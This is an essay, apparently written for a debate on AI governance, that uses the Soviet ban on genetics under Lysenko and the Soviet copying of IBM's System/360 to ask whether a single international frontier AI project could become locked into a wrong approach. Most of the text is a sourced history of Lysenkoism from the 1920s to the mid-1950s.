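# Lysenkoism and the Soviet copying of IBM computers as lessons for an international AI project

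## The two Soviet cases and the question they raise

In an international AI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Some people propose making such a project the only place where anyone may do this work. If all frontier development took place in one project, could it commit to a wrong approach and then be unable to abandon it?

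Two episodes from Soviet history serve as warnings in this debate. The first is Lysenkoism, which was both a doctrine and a political campaign. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko held that treating an organism can change its heredity, and the campaign made this doctrine compulsory and outlawed genetics. Supporters called it Michurinist biology, after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin, but *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that Michurin had died by then and that his main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. The second episode began in the late 1960s, when the Soviet state chose to build its main line of civilian computers to the design of the American IBM System/360. The Soviet Union and its allies in Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, worked together on the resulting machines, known as the Unified System (ES) or Ryad.

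Lysenko's theory was false, and the state imposed it by force. Geneticists lost their posts, and some were shot or died in prison. The computing case was very different. System/360 was a working design that sold well, and the two senior officials who had argued for a different foreign model moved to other jobs. The genetics case therefore raises the question of whether a central authority can hold a whole country to an error. A less obvious question, raised by the computing case, is whether a choice that looked reasonable at the time can become harmful and hard to reverse.

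### Who decided Soviet science

Almost all Soviet research took place inside one public sector, headed by the Communist Party. *Science Policy in the Soviet Union*, a 1980 study by Cocks for the US National Science Foundation, describes this system mainly as it stood in the 1960s and 1970s. The Party had no formal responsibility for research, but its Central Committee, working through a small Politburo and Secretariat, set national priorities and controlled careers. The committee or its local counterparts screened and approved every major appointment in scientific and educational institutions. The government itself, the Council of Ministers, organised the work, and issued joint decrees with the Central Committee on questions of fundamental importance.

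Below them, each industrial ministry had its own research institutes and design bureaus. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the economic plans. The Academy of Sciences was an honour society of elected scholars that also owned the country's leading institutes for basic research. It reported directly to the Council of Ministers. VASKhNIL, the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, was a specialised academy under the Ministry of Agriculture. Most universities answered to a ministry of higher education.

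VASKhNIL had no formal power over university departments or institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Its August 1948 session could ban genetics throughout the Soviet Union only because the Central Committee had approved Lysenko's report beforehand.

Every year the government agreed on a total budget with each academy or ministry, which passed the money down to its institutes, largely as block grants. The total tended to follow the previous year's. In the 1960s the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences' funding rose four to six percent a year, almost automatically. Cocks writes that because grants went to institutions rather than projects, shutting an unproductive institute was nearly impossible and getting a new idea accepted was difficult.

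Institutes needed more than money, because equipment came through a separate supply plan, and an institute that needed something missing from the plan waited a long time or went without. A state commission approved advanced degrees and senior academic appointments. From 1965 a State Committee for Science and Technology could order institutes to open, close, or stop work it judged redundant or worthless. So an institute in good standing could continue for years without clear direction, while several offices could take away the posts, degrees, equipment and budget of a line of research that had lost official favour.

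A field was more exposed when it had fewer possible funders. In 1975, state and republic budgets covered 90 percent of spending by agricultural research institutes. At the industrial ministries' institutes, the central budget covered only about 20 to 25 percent of the work, and the ministries' own funds and contracts covered the rest. A computer designer therefore had more possible funders than a plant geneticist. But these figures date from a generation after the 1948 ban on genetics, so they can only suggest how research was funded at the time of the ban.

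Little of the planning machinery existed under Stalin. Institutes drew up annual plans, but Cocks calls them meaningless. The state began to plan new technology as a whole only in 1949, and added assignments for scientific research in 1956. Yet under Stalin, political control reached into scientific theory itself. The Party banned genetics without a working research plan, using approval from top leaders, dismissals and ministerial orders. By contrast, the decision to copy IBM computers went through commissions, plans and decrees.

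Even the later system was much less unified than it looked. In 1972 nearly 140 ministries had research establishments, and ministries sometimes ignored the committees meant to coordinate them. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, centrally coordinated plans accounted for only 40 percent of research spending in the 1966–1970 five-year plan, and most of the rest went to projects that began at lower levels.

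A central authority is a body whose decision binds every institution able to fund or carry out the work. The Central Committee could act as one when it chose to, but the coordinating committees often could not. Where control was loose, a rejected line of research could continue in a refuge, meaning an institution with its own patron and budget.

### Heredity

Genetics explains inheritance by genes, units in the cells that parents pass to their offspring. Mutations are changes in genes that arise regardless of what the organism needs. Selection follows, either in nature, where plants that suit their surroundings leave more offspring, or on a farm, where the breeder chooses which plants to keep growing. An older idea, usually linked to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the inheritance of acquired characters, in which organisms pass on changes they undergo during their lives. Lysenko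 held a version of this idea and denied that genes exist.

The practical side of the doctrine began with vernalization, the chilling of moist seed before sowing. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will form ears, so farmers normally sow it in autumn. Chilled seed can be sown in spring instead. The effect is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before Lysenko, but according to Borinskaya and colleagues, those researchers had not seen it raise yields. Lysenko claimed that it would raise yields and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

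In principle, the claim about heredity is easy to check by sowing untreated seed from treated plants in spring and seeing whether it ripens. If Lysenko was right, a hungry country could remake its crops in a few seasons by treating them, without the seed collections, trained breeders and years of selection it would need if the geneticists were right.

### Programs and the machines they run on

A mainframe is a large central computer that processes data for a whole organisation. Until the mid-1960s, a program written for one model generally would not run on another. According to IBM's own history of the period, anyone who bought a new computer system had to discard their existing programs and write new ones.

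System/360, which IBM announced on 7 April 1964, changed this by separating a computer's architecture from its hardware. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) uses "architecture" for the system as a programmer sees it, meaning the instructions, data formats and interfaces that a program relies on, not the circuits that implement them. Six models with a fiftyfold range of performance shared one architecture.

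The aim was software compatibility, the ability of one computer to run programs written for another without changes. Under the strict standard set by IBM's designers, a valid program that ran on one model had to run on any other that had at least the storage, devices and optional features the program required, as long as the program's logic did not implicitly depend on the machine's speed.

Small differences can make computers incompatible. System/360 handled data in groups of eight bits, while two of the main Soviet machines, the BESM-6 and the Minsk-32, used groups of six and seven bits respectively. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a participant's account on computer-museum.ru by one of the Unified System's chief designers, describes a country full of computers, storage units and printers that did not work together.

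An organisation with years of payroll, stock-control and engineering programs has a strong reason to stay with the architecture those programs need, even if a rival sells a better machine. Greenstein (1995), in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, used US federal agencies' own studies and concluded that mainframes of the late 1970s had many of the features of lock-in. Greenstein (1997) traced the cost of switching mainly to operating systems and application software, and found that buyers who saw the problem coming could write their programs and run their purchasing in ways that made a later change cheaper.

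IBM already had about two-thirds of the American market in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*, so many programs were likely to be written for whatever architecture it chose. Adopting that architecture appealed to the Soviet Union, which was short of software, because it would give access to programs that others had already written. It would also tie Soviet users to the architecture.

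### What counts as lock-in

*Knowledge and Networks* defines lock-in, in its ordinary sense, as being stuck with a former choice because an alternative is no longer feasible. This can happen without anyone intending it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two techniques, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. After *n* people have adopted technique A, it is worth 10 + *n*/10 to the next user. Technique B is worth 4 + 3*n*/10 after the same number of adoptions. The two would be equally valuable at 30 adoptions each, and at 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. Later users choose A for the same reason, so B never gets the users who would have made it the better choice. Lock-in is stronger where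 parts must fit one another, as railway wheels must fit the track, and where investments are expensive to undo.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people with any foresight would stay in such a trap. They argue that the owner of B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then recover the loss, and that if escape would cost more than it gained, staying is efficient. Puffert answers that with a new technology people usually cannot foresee the later payoffs.

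The argument counts both for and against central authority. A single decision-maker can move everyone to B at once, which Arthur's scattered users cannot do. But it can also choose A by decree and abolish B, and then no discount will bring B back.

A definition that fits the Soviet cases has to cover decrees as well as markets. Lock-in, in this wider sense, is a choice that stays in force after evidence turns against it, because rivals have lost the people, money, permission or users they need. To establish it, one has to show three things:

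1. An authority made one option binding.
2. Rivals lost the means to continue.
3. The choice outlived contrary evidence.

A case that meets only some of these conditions is milder. A government that withdraws a binding order when it fails has corrected its mistake. If the losing side keeps a laboratory and a budget, work on the rejected approach can continue, and the approach may return.

Evidence against Lysenko's claims is much easier to identify than evidence against copying IBM, because a field trial could refute what Lysenko said. An architecture is neither true nor false, so a critic of the copying has to show that the copies came late or performed poorly, and that some other course open to Soviet engineers in the 1960s would have done better. The second claim is about machines that nobody built on the same scale, so it will always be more open to dispute than a wheat yield.

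### The two histories side by side

Most of the chronology, from Lysenko's rise to the end of the Soviet Union, comes from Borinskaya and colleagues and from computer-museum.ru.

| Year | Genetics | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov becomes president of VASKhNIL; specialists advise testing vernalization before wide use | |
| 1931 | The state orders immediate use of vernalization | |
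| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL | |
| 1940 | Police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in 1943 | |
| 1948 | The August session of VASKhNIL ends legal genetics | |
| 1953 | Stalin dies; Nikita Khrushchev, the next leader, comes to support Lysenko | |
| 1956–57 | Genetics laboratories open in physics institutes, and a new genetics institute in Novosibirsk | |
| 1964 | Khrushchev falls and Lysenko loses government support | IBM announces System/360 |
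| 1967 | | A state commission recommends IBM's architecture |
| 1969 | | Senior officials and scientists confirm the choice |
| 1971 | | The first Unified System computer passes its tests |
| 1973 | | Six models are complete |
| Mid-1980s | The tacit ban on criticising Lysenko ends | |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | The Soviet Union dissolves |

Historians disagree about when genetics returned. Siegelbaum writes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that all genetic research stopped until the mid-1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the genetics laboratories of 1956–57. The mid-1960s better fits the general return of genetics to teaching. The ban lasted about eight years if it ended when research resumed, or about sixteen if it ended when teaching resumed.

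The Soviet Union had changed by the time of the computing decision. When the commission recommended IBM's architecture in January 1967, Stalin had been dead for almost fourteen years and geneticists were working legally again.

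## How genetics was banned in the Soviet Union

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s, and the government funded it willingly because it expected better crops. Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries for breeders to use. He headed the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry (VIR) and the Academy of Sciences' first genetics institute. He also organised breeding stations across the country and a state system for testing new varieties. The American geneticists Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller came to work in the Soviet Union. In January 1929 more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. A year later Vavilov wrote to a colleague that conditions for research kept improving and that the need for geneticists was great.

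### Hunger and the promise of quick results

By then Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms, and harvests suffered. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. The government wanted better crops at once. According to the biologist Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), a 1931 decree cut the time allowed for breeding a new variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. The new wheat was supposed to yield well and withstand cold, drought and disease.

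Medvedev writes that Vavilov and most geneticists thought these targets unreachable, but Borinskaya and colleagues write that the geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years. Both accounts may be right if the geneticists ended up promising what the decree required. Lysenko said he could produce the new varieties in two to three years.

Lysenko was a peasant's son who had studied the effect of cold on crops at a VIR station in Azerbaijan. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* quotes an early visitor who found him a fearless and talented experimenter, but uneducated and extremely egotistical. His vernalization method soon won the support of Ukraine's commissar for agriculture. In November 1929 four specialists wrote in a farming newspaper that the method was promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the government ordered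 its immediate use anyway.

Farms tested the treatment in place of a proper trial, which would have compared treated and untreated seed over several seasons and used statistics to judge whether any difference was larger than chance would produce. By 1935 the farms had found that the treatment took too much labour and could stop seed from germinating.

Lysenko survived such results in several ways. He rejected statistics, so he never had to show that a gain was more than luck. He announced successes before standard tests had confirmed them, and when one method failed he promised a bigger harvest from the next. He also blamed his failures on enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was already looking for enemies throughout the country.

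At first, Vavilov helped Lysenko in good faith, after the commissar for agriculture asked him in the wake of the famine to give Lysenko's work full assistance. Roll-Hansen (1988) regards this as part of a wider pattern in which genuine scientists cooperated with Lysenko voluntarily. Many of them wanted science to serve the new society better, and debates on science policy came to accept a "practice criterion", under which practical success shows whether a theory is true. That test is reasonable if someone measures success honestly, but when the only figures came from Lysenko and officials who had already backed him, it let them overrule the specialists.

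From 1932 Lysenko also had help from Isaak Prezent, who headed a society of Marxist biologists and turned Lysenko's farming methods into a general theory of heredity. Rispoli considers their relationship crucial to Lysenko's change from a simple plant breeder into a political force.

### The arrests

The government removed Vavilov as president of VASKhNIL in 1935. In April 1937, during Stalin's Great Purge, Lysenko complained at a meeting of the academy's leaders that they were giving his work too little support. The president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies were shot soon afterwards. Between 1936 and 1938 the state executed 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Nikolai Tulaikov, one of the four specialists who had advised testing vernalization, was among the dead.

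The purge removed many of the senior people who could have opposed Lysenko, and in 1938 he became president of the academy. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists and agronomists who were killed, and because the purge killed people in every profession, not all of their deaths can be attributed to the dispute over heredity.

Vavilov still headed his two institutes. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained about him to the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, calling his public statements anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues say that this complaint led to Vavilov's arrest. Medvedev describes a slower process in which the Politburo twice discussed the accusations without reaching a decision, partly because Vavilov was so well known abroad. In July 1940 the commissar for agriculture sent him to collect plants in western Ukraine. Once he had left Leningrad, the secret police chief, Lavrenty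 Beria, asked Molotov for permission to arrest him. Neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the papers, and Medvedev believes this was meant to hide their part in the arrest. A court sentenced Vavilov to death in 1941. The authorities reduced the sentence to 20 years, and he starved to death in a Saratov prison in January 1943.

Lysenko took over the genetics institute, and Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides, took over VIR. Eichfeld dismissed almost all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of VIR's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and another twelve spent many years in prison or exile.

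Even so, genetics was still legal. Schools and universities taught it, laboratories worked on it, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko until 1948. Medvedev dates the suppression of classical genetics to 1939, but Siegelbaum writes in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* that genetic research survived the purge. Siegelbaum's account fits the post-war years better, because geneticists then had enough posts and allies to challenge Lysenko seriously.

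### The critics recover, 1945–48

After the war, biologists of many specialties wrote to the Central Committee to complain about Lysenko's intolerance of criticism. The Academy of Sciences, which VASKhNIL did not control, became the main centre of resistance. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother, became its president in July 1945. That December, the Academy's leaders protested against Lysenko's election to its governing Presidium, citing his poor scientific reputation. In 1946 the Academy elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin as a corresponding member over Lysenko's objections and began planning an institute for him. If the institute had opened, it would have given geneticists a refuge with its own budget.

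Lysenko also made new opponents by denying that members of the same species compete with one another. That competition is central to Darwin's account of natural selection, so botanists and zoologists with no stake in the dispute over genes joined his critics. They attacked his views at conferences in Moscow in November 1947 and February 1948.

They did not know that Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side. At the end of 1946, during another famine, Stalin had given Lysenko seed of a branching wheat with unusually large ears. Lysenko reported on the first harvest in a letter of 27 October 1947. The Odessa plot had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare, half the regional average, and frost had destroyed the crop at Omsk. He also asked for administrative measures against the geneticists.

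Stalin replied four days later. He blamed the bad harvest on the choice of sites, suggested that the wheat would do better near Kiev, and promised the government's support. He also wrote that Michurin's position was the only scientific one, and that people who denied the inheritance of acquired characters were not worth discussing. The poor results, which Lysenko himself had reported to him, did not change Stalin's mind.

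The letter was private, and the public argument continued. In December 1947 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist, took charge of the science section in the Central Committee's propaganda department. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, ranked second in the Party after Stalin. On 10 April 1948 the younger Zhdanov told a meeting of Party lecturers that both schools of biology had achievements, and that Lysenko had done direct harm by trying to suppress the other. He warned that in science "any monopoly leads to decay". Alexei Kojevnikov (1997) quotes the lecture in *Игры сталинской демократии и идеологические дискуссии в советской науке*, a study of Party-run disputes in late Stalinist science. Zhdanov said he was giving only his own opinion, and he had not obtained the top Party leaders' approval.

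Lysenko complained to Stalin a week later. When Stalin did not answer, Lysenko wrote to the minister of agriculture offering to resign. The Central Committee controlled Lysenko's appointment, so the matter went up to the Politburo.

According to a deputy premier's diary, which Medvedev quotes, Stalin said at a meeting on 31 May that the Party had no room for personal opinions. He admitted that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed watching, but said he would not let anyone destroy him.

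Yuri Zhdanov partly backed down in a letter to Stalin dated 10 July (Zhdanov, 1948, *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*). He apologised for trying to reconcile the two sides, saying that in science, as in politics, principles had to win. But he still wrote that Lysenko had produced no important crop varieties and was a weak leader of agricultural science.

Historians disagree about whether the geneticists could have won. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, because the Cold War made scientists with Western ties look suspect and the famine created a need for a scapegoat. Kojevnikov argues that the Party's disputes had fixed rules but no predetermined outcome, and that Lysenko won because he handled the dispute better than his inexperienced opponent, by presenting himself as the victim of a powerful official. Stalin's letter of October 1947 is strong evidence that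 his preference was already settled. Medvedev takes its text from a 1998 publication, which appeared a year after Kojevnikov's article. But Kojevnikov's account helps explain the timing, since Stalin let the critics continue for seven months after writing the letter and acted only when Lysenko complained about a Party official.

### The session of August 1948

The first plan was a Party resolution on biology, which Andrei Zhdanov drafted, but Stalin preferred a verdict from a meeting of scientists. On 15 July the Politburo agreed that Lysenko would give a report to VASKhNIL and that some of his followers would join the academy. Kojevnikov compares the arrangement to a Party congress, whose vote ended a dispute for good and carried more official weight than any single leader's word.

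The government appointed 35 new full members. VASKhNIL's *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), the official record of the session, reports that 47 full members took part. If all 35 new members attended, they made up about three-quarters of the full members present.

Stalin himself went through all 49 pages of Lysenko's report and edited it. Two researchers, V. Esakov and Kirill Rossianov, found the marked-up copy in the Party archive in the early 1990s, and Medvedev describes what they published. Stalin cut a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology, and beside Lysenko's claim that all science has a class basis he wrote, "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He struck out the word "bourgeois" throughout, so that "bourgeois genetics" became "reactionary genetics". He added a sentence saying that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than their opponents. These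 changes made the report's Marxism less crude and committed the report more firmly to the inheritance of acquired characters.

Stalin met Lysenko in the Kremlin on the evening of 27 July and spent about an hour explaining his changes to the report. He told Lysenko to announce at the session that the Central Committee had read and approved it. Medvedev says this was untrue. The approval was Stalin's own, issued in the committee's name, and it gave the session its force over the whole country.

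The session opened on 31 July before about 700 people, including biologists, economists and farm machinery operators. Few of Lysenko's critics from outside the academy knew about it in time to attend. His report took up the first day. On the second, the audience visited his experimental station to see the branching wheat, which he had promised Stalin would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat was yielding 700 to 800.

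Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. They asked for the freedom to go on with their own biology, not for a ban on Lysenko's. Two of them warned that outlawing genetics would damage farming. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that wheat and rye bred by geneticists already grew on millions of hectares. Iosif Rapoport said that chemicals that cause mutations could speed up breeding, and predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are.

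The botanist Petr Zhukovskii offered to accept Lysenko's methods if they worked, and Lysenko responded with results from a tomato experiment. *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (Lysenko, 1948) reports that he grafted a tomato with deeply cut leaves and yellow fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit, then sowed seed from the red fruit. Six of the seedlings had cut leaves, and several of those bore yellow fruit. Lysenko concluded that heredity had passed through the sap, without chromosomes, the structures in the cell nucleus that carry genes.

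Zhukovskii suspected that pollen had crossed between the plants. Lysenko replied that an ordinary cross would have given red fruit in the first generation. But cut leaves and yellow fruit are traits of the variety he had grafted on, so a few stray seeds of that variety would produce the same plants. Lysenko did not tell the audience how many seeds he had sown or describe any ungrafted plants grown for comparison. In the same speech he mocked geneticists for turning biology into "bare statistics".

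The argument was over by then, because Lysenko had opened these closing remarks by declaring that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". The audience gave him a standing ovation. That day *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, printed Yuri Zhdanov's letter. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted at once, without having been shown any new experiment, and four others recanted later. Rapoport refused, so the Party expelled him, and it took him ten years to return to science.

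### Dismissals and closures

The Central Committee's Secretariat began replacing the heads of agricultural and biological institutions on 9 August, two days after the session ended. Vasilii Nemchinov, who had defended the geneticists at his agricultural academy in Moscow, lost his post to one of Lysenko's supporters. Prezent became head of the biology faculty at Moscow State University, and its departments of genetics and Darwinism lost their entire staff.

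On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought the Michurinists. That autumn alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, including 66 professors. A later commission on the history of Soviet genetics estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks. They also had mutant strains destroyed. Geneticists need these living stocks with known mutations for their experiments, and building them up may take years.

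The Academy of Sciences was allowed to carry out its own purge. In *Michurinist Biology* (1948), a decree of 26 August, the Academy's Presidium abolished Dubinin's laboratory and two others. It also removed Ivan Schmalhausen, a leading evolutionary biologist who had spoken against Lysenko at the session, as director of his institute. The decree gave the Academy's biologists new research plans for 1948–50 and removed supporters of genetics from scientific councils and journal editorial boards. Graduate training also had to follow Michurinist biology.

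In a resolution of the same date, *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the Presidium confessed that it had supported geneticists in at least five of its institutions. Sergei Vavilov publicly endorsed the doctrine of Lysenko, who had denounced Vavilov's brother. He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." His compliance let the Academy run its own purge, and it lost fewer people than the universities did.

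The arrests of the 1930s had removed individual geneticists, but the field survived. The orders of August 1948 applied to every institution that could employ a geneticist, and took away the jobs, laboratories, students and journals that geneticists needed for their work. Geneticists dismissed from a university could no longer move to the Academy and continue their research there.

### Appeal and compulsion

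Lysenko's doctrine appealed to people in power. It promised quick harvests, and it came from a man of peasant birth who spoke plainly and tied his theory to work in the fields. Stalin's interest was more personal. He had believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics since his youth, and after the war he grew lemon trees in a greenhouse outside Moscow. He also insisted on planting lemon groves in Crimea, where the frost killed them.

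But a doctrine can attract scientists without becoming compulsory. Lamarck's ideas also had a strong following among French biologists, yet France never banned genetics. Some of its leading biologists, including Jacques Monod, condemned the August session.

The Party's methods could also favour good science. In 1950 it intervened in linguistics, where the followers of Nikolai Marr taught a revolutionary, anti-Western theory of language that Kojevnikov likens to Lysenko's biology. The Party rejected this home-grown theory and restored the comparative linguistics that scholars abroad accepted. In both biology and linguistics, the Party could end a dispute by decree, and the outcome depended on which side had won over Stalin.

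In biology, fear increased that power. Iurii Polianskii, a zoologist and war veteran who lost his post at Leningrad University, recalled in 1987 that people had feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends more than they had feared for themselves. Agreement under such pressure is weak evidence of what scientists believed. Pavel Lukianenko, another former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the August session that his work rested on Michurinist biology.

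## What the ban on genetics cost and how it ended

The ban ended careers and kept Soviet biologists out of genetics while the field was advancing fastest abroad. The evidence is much weaker for many writers' claim that it also ruined Soviet harvests, and some scholars with no sympathy for Lysenko's theory doubt that claim.

### People and teaching

Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the commission on the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that the purge after the August session affected several thousand people. His estimate includes people who were only demoted, so it cannot be used to tell how many left biology. Many of those dismissed found work in the same field or a neighbouring one. The historian David Joravsky traced the careers of Soviet biologists and agricultural scientists and found that most of Lysenko's opponents escaped arrest, though many lost their jobs.

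Some scientists suffered far worse than a change of job. Borinskaya and colleagues report that Konstantin Murashinskii, a specialist in fungi at Omsk, killed himself after he refused to accept the results of the August session and was accused of fascism. The plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, who had publicly criticised Lysenko in 1947, also killed himself.

The damage to teaching is easier to date. In 1963 Mikhail Lobashev, a geneticist whom Leningrad University had dismissed in 1948, published the country's first genetics textbook since the August session. Young (1978), in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*, gives a longer gap, with no genetics textbooks between 1938 and the early 1960s, and says that generations of medical students learned no genetics at all. Young had met former biologists in Moscow in 1971 who had taken refuge in the history of science. Both accounts can be true, because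 universities taught genetics until 1948 and could have used older books. Pressure on textbooks did begin early, as *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) dates the first appearance of Michurinist biology in school and college textbooks to 1937–39.

Even by the shorter count, a student who entered university in 1948 could graduate, earn a research degree and start lecturing before a new Soviet genetics textbook appeared.

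### Research

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genes. Over the next dozen years, biologists outside the Soviet Union worked out how cells use genes to make proteins and deciphered most of the genetic code. Soviet geneticists had been among the world's best in the 1920s and would probably have contributed to this work without the ban, but nobody can say which discoveries they would have made.

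Some new genetics research reached Soviet readers despite the ban. According to Young, Watson and Crick's article appeared in an obscure Soviet volume on nucleotide chemistry, which sold out immediately.

The August session also encouraged other bad science. At meetings on physiology, cell biology and microbiology in 1950, the academies of sciences and of medical sciences condemned leading work in those fields. They praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured living matter, and Gevork Boshian, who claimed that viruses turn into bacteria and back. Officials planned a similar meeting against quantum physics and relativity, but called it off because nuclear research mattered too much to the military. The physicists kept their standing and used it a few years later to help the geneticists.

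### Harvests

Vernalization barely raised yields. In 1935 the breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed a large set of yield data and found a gain of about 4 kilograms per hectare, according to the magazine Huxley. Lysenko had claimed 20 times as much. The measured gain was about half a percent of an ordinary wheat harvest in the 1940s. Farms had to sow twice as much seed to make up for damaged grains, and the extra seed would have weighed far more than the 4 kilograms gained per hectare. The treatment also raised the risk of covered smut, a fungal disease.

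Lysenko also claimed that members of a species do not compete, which implied that trees could grow in tight clusters. Between 1949 and 1952 the state planted trees this way in belts meant to shelter fields from the wind. The scheme failed, and Young cites an estimate that cluster planting wasted a billion roubles.

These losses were real, but they may not have reduced national harvests. In a 1976 essay, the American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins examined Soviet wheat yields and, according to Young, found no sign that Lysenkoism had lowered them. Both worked on evolutionary genetics and had no reason to protect Lysenko's theory, though as Marxists they wanted to explain the movement by more than Stalin's personal power. Joravsky, whose politics were quite different, also doubted the usual account that Lysenkoism ruined Soviet agriculture.

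Their doubts are reasonable but limited. Anyone who blames Lysenko for a collapse in wheat yields has to show that yields collapsed. But average yields also depend on weather, fertiliser, machinery and land quality. From 1954 Khrushchev's Virgin Lands campaign put huge areas of dry steppe under grain, which would lower the average, while more tractors and fertiliser would raise it, whatever the quality of the seed. To measure the ban's effect, we would need to know how much Soviet farms would have harvested if genetics had stayed legal, and no series of actual yields can show that. Steady yields might also mean that farms and breeders were quietly ignoring Lysenko, in which case they would be little evidence that his doctrine was harmless.

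Tauger (2014), in *Retrospective for Yale Agrarian Studies*, found that the official Soviet statistics for the 1932 harvest were forecasts, and that the collective farms' annual reports showed a much smaller crop. Any comparison that starts from the official figures of the early 1930s may therefore use too high a baseline.

Hybrid maize is a better place than wheat to look for a loss. Breeders make it by pollinating maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines, and then crossing two of those lines. The offspring are unusually productive. American farmers switched to hybrids in the 1930s and 1940s. Lysenko's school opposed the method because it held that inbreeding spoils plants, and Soviet farms took up hybrids widely only after Khrushchev began buying American seed in 1955. Wheat statistics would not show this delay. Lysenko may not account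 for all of it, because farmers have to buy fresh hybrid seed every year, and the war would have held back the seed industry they depend on under any theory of heredity.

Lysenko did not cause the Soviet famines. The government first ordered farms to use vernalization in 1931, too late for the method to explain the famine of 1932–33. Most historians blame that famine on forced collectivisation and the seizure of grain, but Tauger blames drought, plant disease and pests. The post-war famine, which killed about two million people, came before the ban on genetics.

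### Breeders who kept working

The best evidence that the ban was incomplete is the work of Pavel Lukianenko, the breeder who assured the August session that his wheat owed everything to Michurinist biology. Lukianenko worked in Krasnodar, far from Moscow, and avoided open quarrels with Lysenko. In 1935 his wife and colleague Polina had crossed an American wheat with an Argentine one that was partly descended from Japanese dwarf varieties. After nearly two decades of further crossing, the line produced Bezostaya-4, which the government approved in 1955, and then Bezostaya-1, which was better still. Bezostaya-1 resisted rust, and its short, strong stem could hold up a heavy ear in wind and rain. The best farms harvested as much as six tonnes per hectare, twice their previous yield. By the late 1960s it covered at least 13 million hectares in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, Turkey and Iran.

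Tauger compares this programme to the work of Norman Borlaug, the American breeder whose short-stemmed Mexican wheats began the Green Revolution. The two men had the same aims and used some of the same parent plants, and Lukianenko started first. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov take Lukianenko's success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less thorough than historians used to think.

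That seems right for plant breeding, but not for the whole of genetics. Breeders could cross wheat varieties on ordinary genetic principles and credit Michurin in the annual report. Researchers who studied fruit fly chromosomes could not disguise their work that way, and officials had destroyed many of the flies.

Some geneticists got around the ban in smaller ways, by writing research plans that would get past the censors or publishing normal work with a few Lysenkoist paragraphs added as camouflage. Nikolai Vavilov's old institute, VIR, sent out 130 collecting expeditions between 1946 and 1965. They brought back about 200,000 new plant samples, the raw material for the kind of breeding he had planned. Because the Academy's purge under Sergei Vavilov was milder, more biologists were still in their posts when the political climate changed.

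### Lysenko after Stalin

Official support for Lysenko was already weakening before Stalin died. Stalin had received reports of Lysenko's failures, and in 1951 the Party expelled Lysenko's chief theorist, Isaak Prezent. The next year Stalin allowed the *Botanical Journal* to print an attack on Lysenko's ideas about how species arise. Borinskaya and colleagues read these events as signs that Lysenko was about to lose power.

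Stalin's death in March 1953 may therefore have saved Lysenko. Khrushchev needed better harvests as badly as Stalin had, and Lysenko promised them again. In 1954 Lysenko wrote a scientific memorandum supporting the Virgin Lands campaign. Khrushchev had not ordered the ban on genetics and had no need to defend it for its own sake, but he trusted Lysenko, the man behind it, on farming, the subject he cared about most.

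Khrushchev loosened censorship, and biologists took advantage of the change. The Central Committee let several journals debate Lysenko's views on species. Between 1953 and 1955, two defenders of genetics ran the biology faculty at Leningrad University and rehired colleagues who had lost their posts in 1948. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on genetics there in 1955, while officials were still suspicious of the subject.

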